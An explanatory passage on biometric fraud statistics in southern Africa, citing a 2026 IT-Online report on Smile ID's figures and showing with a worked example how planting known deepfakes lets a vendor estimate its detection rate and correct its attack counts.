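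New sensors also change fraud statistics. IT-Online's *AI is fueling biometric fraud in southern Africa* (2026) reports that signals from the phone app triggered nearly 90 percent of the fraud blocks at the vendor Smile ID in 2025, up from 68 percent in 2024. The increase may mean that attackers changed their methods or that the app started to collect better signals.

The same article links nearly nine in ten rejected biometric checks in southern Africa to "AI-assisted impersonation and spoofing". More than half of those were selfies that didn't match the claimed identity. An impostor can submit his own face without using AI, and some of the rejected people may have been honest customers the matcher failed to recognise.

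A vendor could make its statistics much more informative by planting deepfakes in its own system every year. Suppose planted tests show that the detection rate rose from 30 to 45 percent while detections rose from 1,200 to 3,180. Dividing detections by the detection rate gives about 4,000 deepfakes in the first year and 7,070 in the second, so attacks rose by 77 percent, not the 165 percent by which detections rose. The correction works only if the planted deepfakes resemble those that attackers use each year. If the vendor kept planting old deepfakes that its detector had learned to recognise, it would overestimate its detection rate and underestimate the number of attacks.
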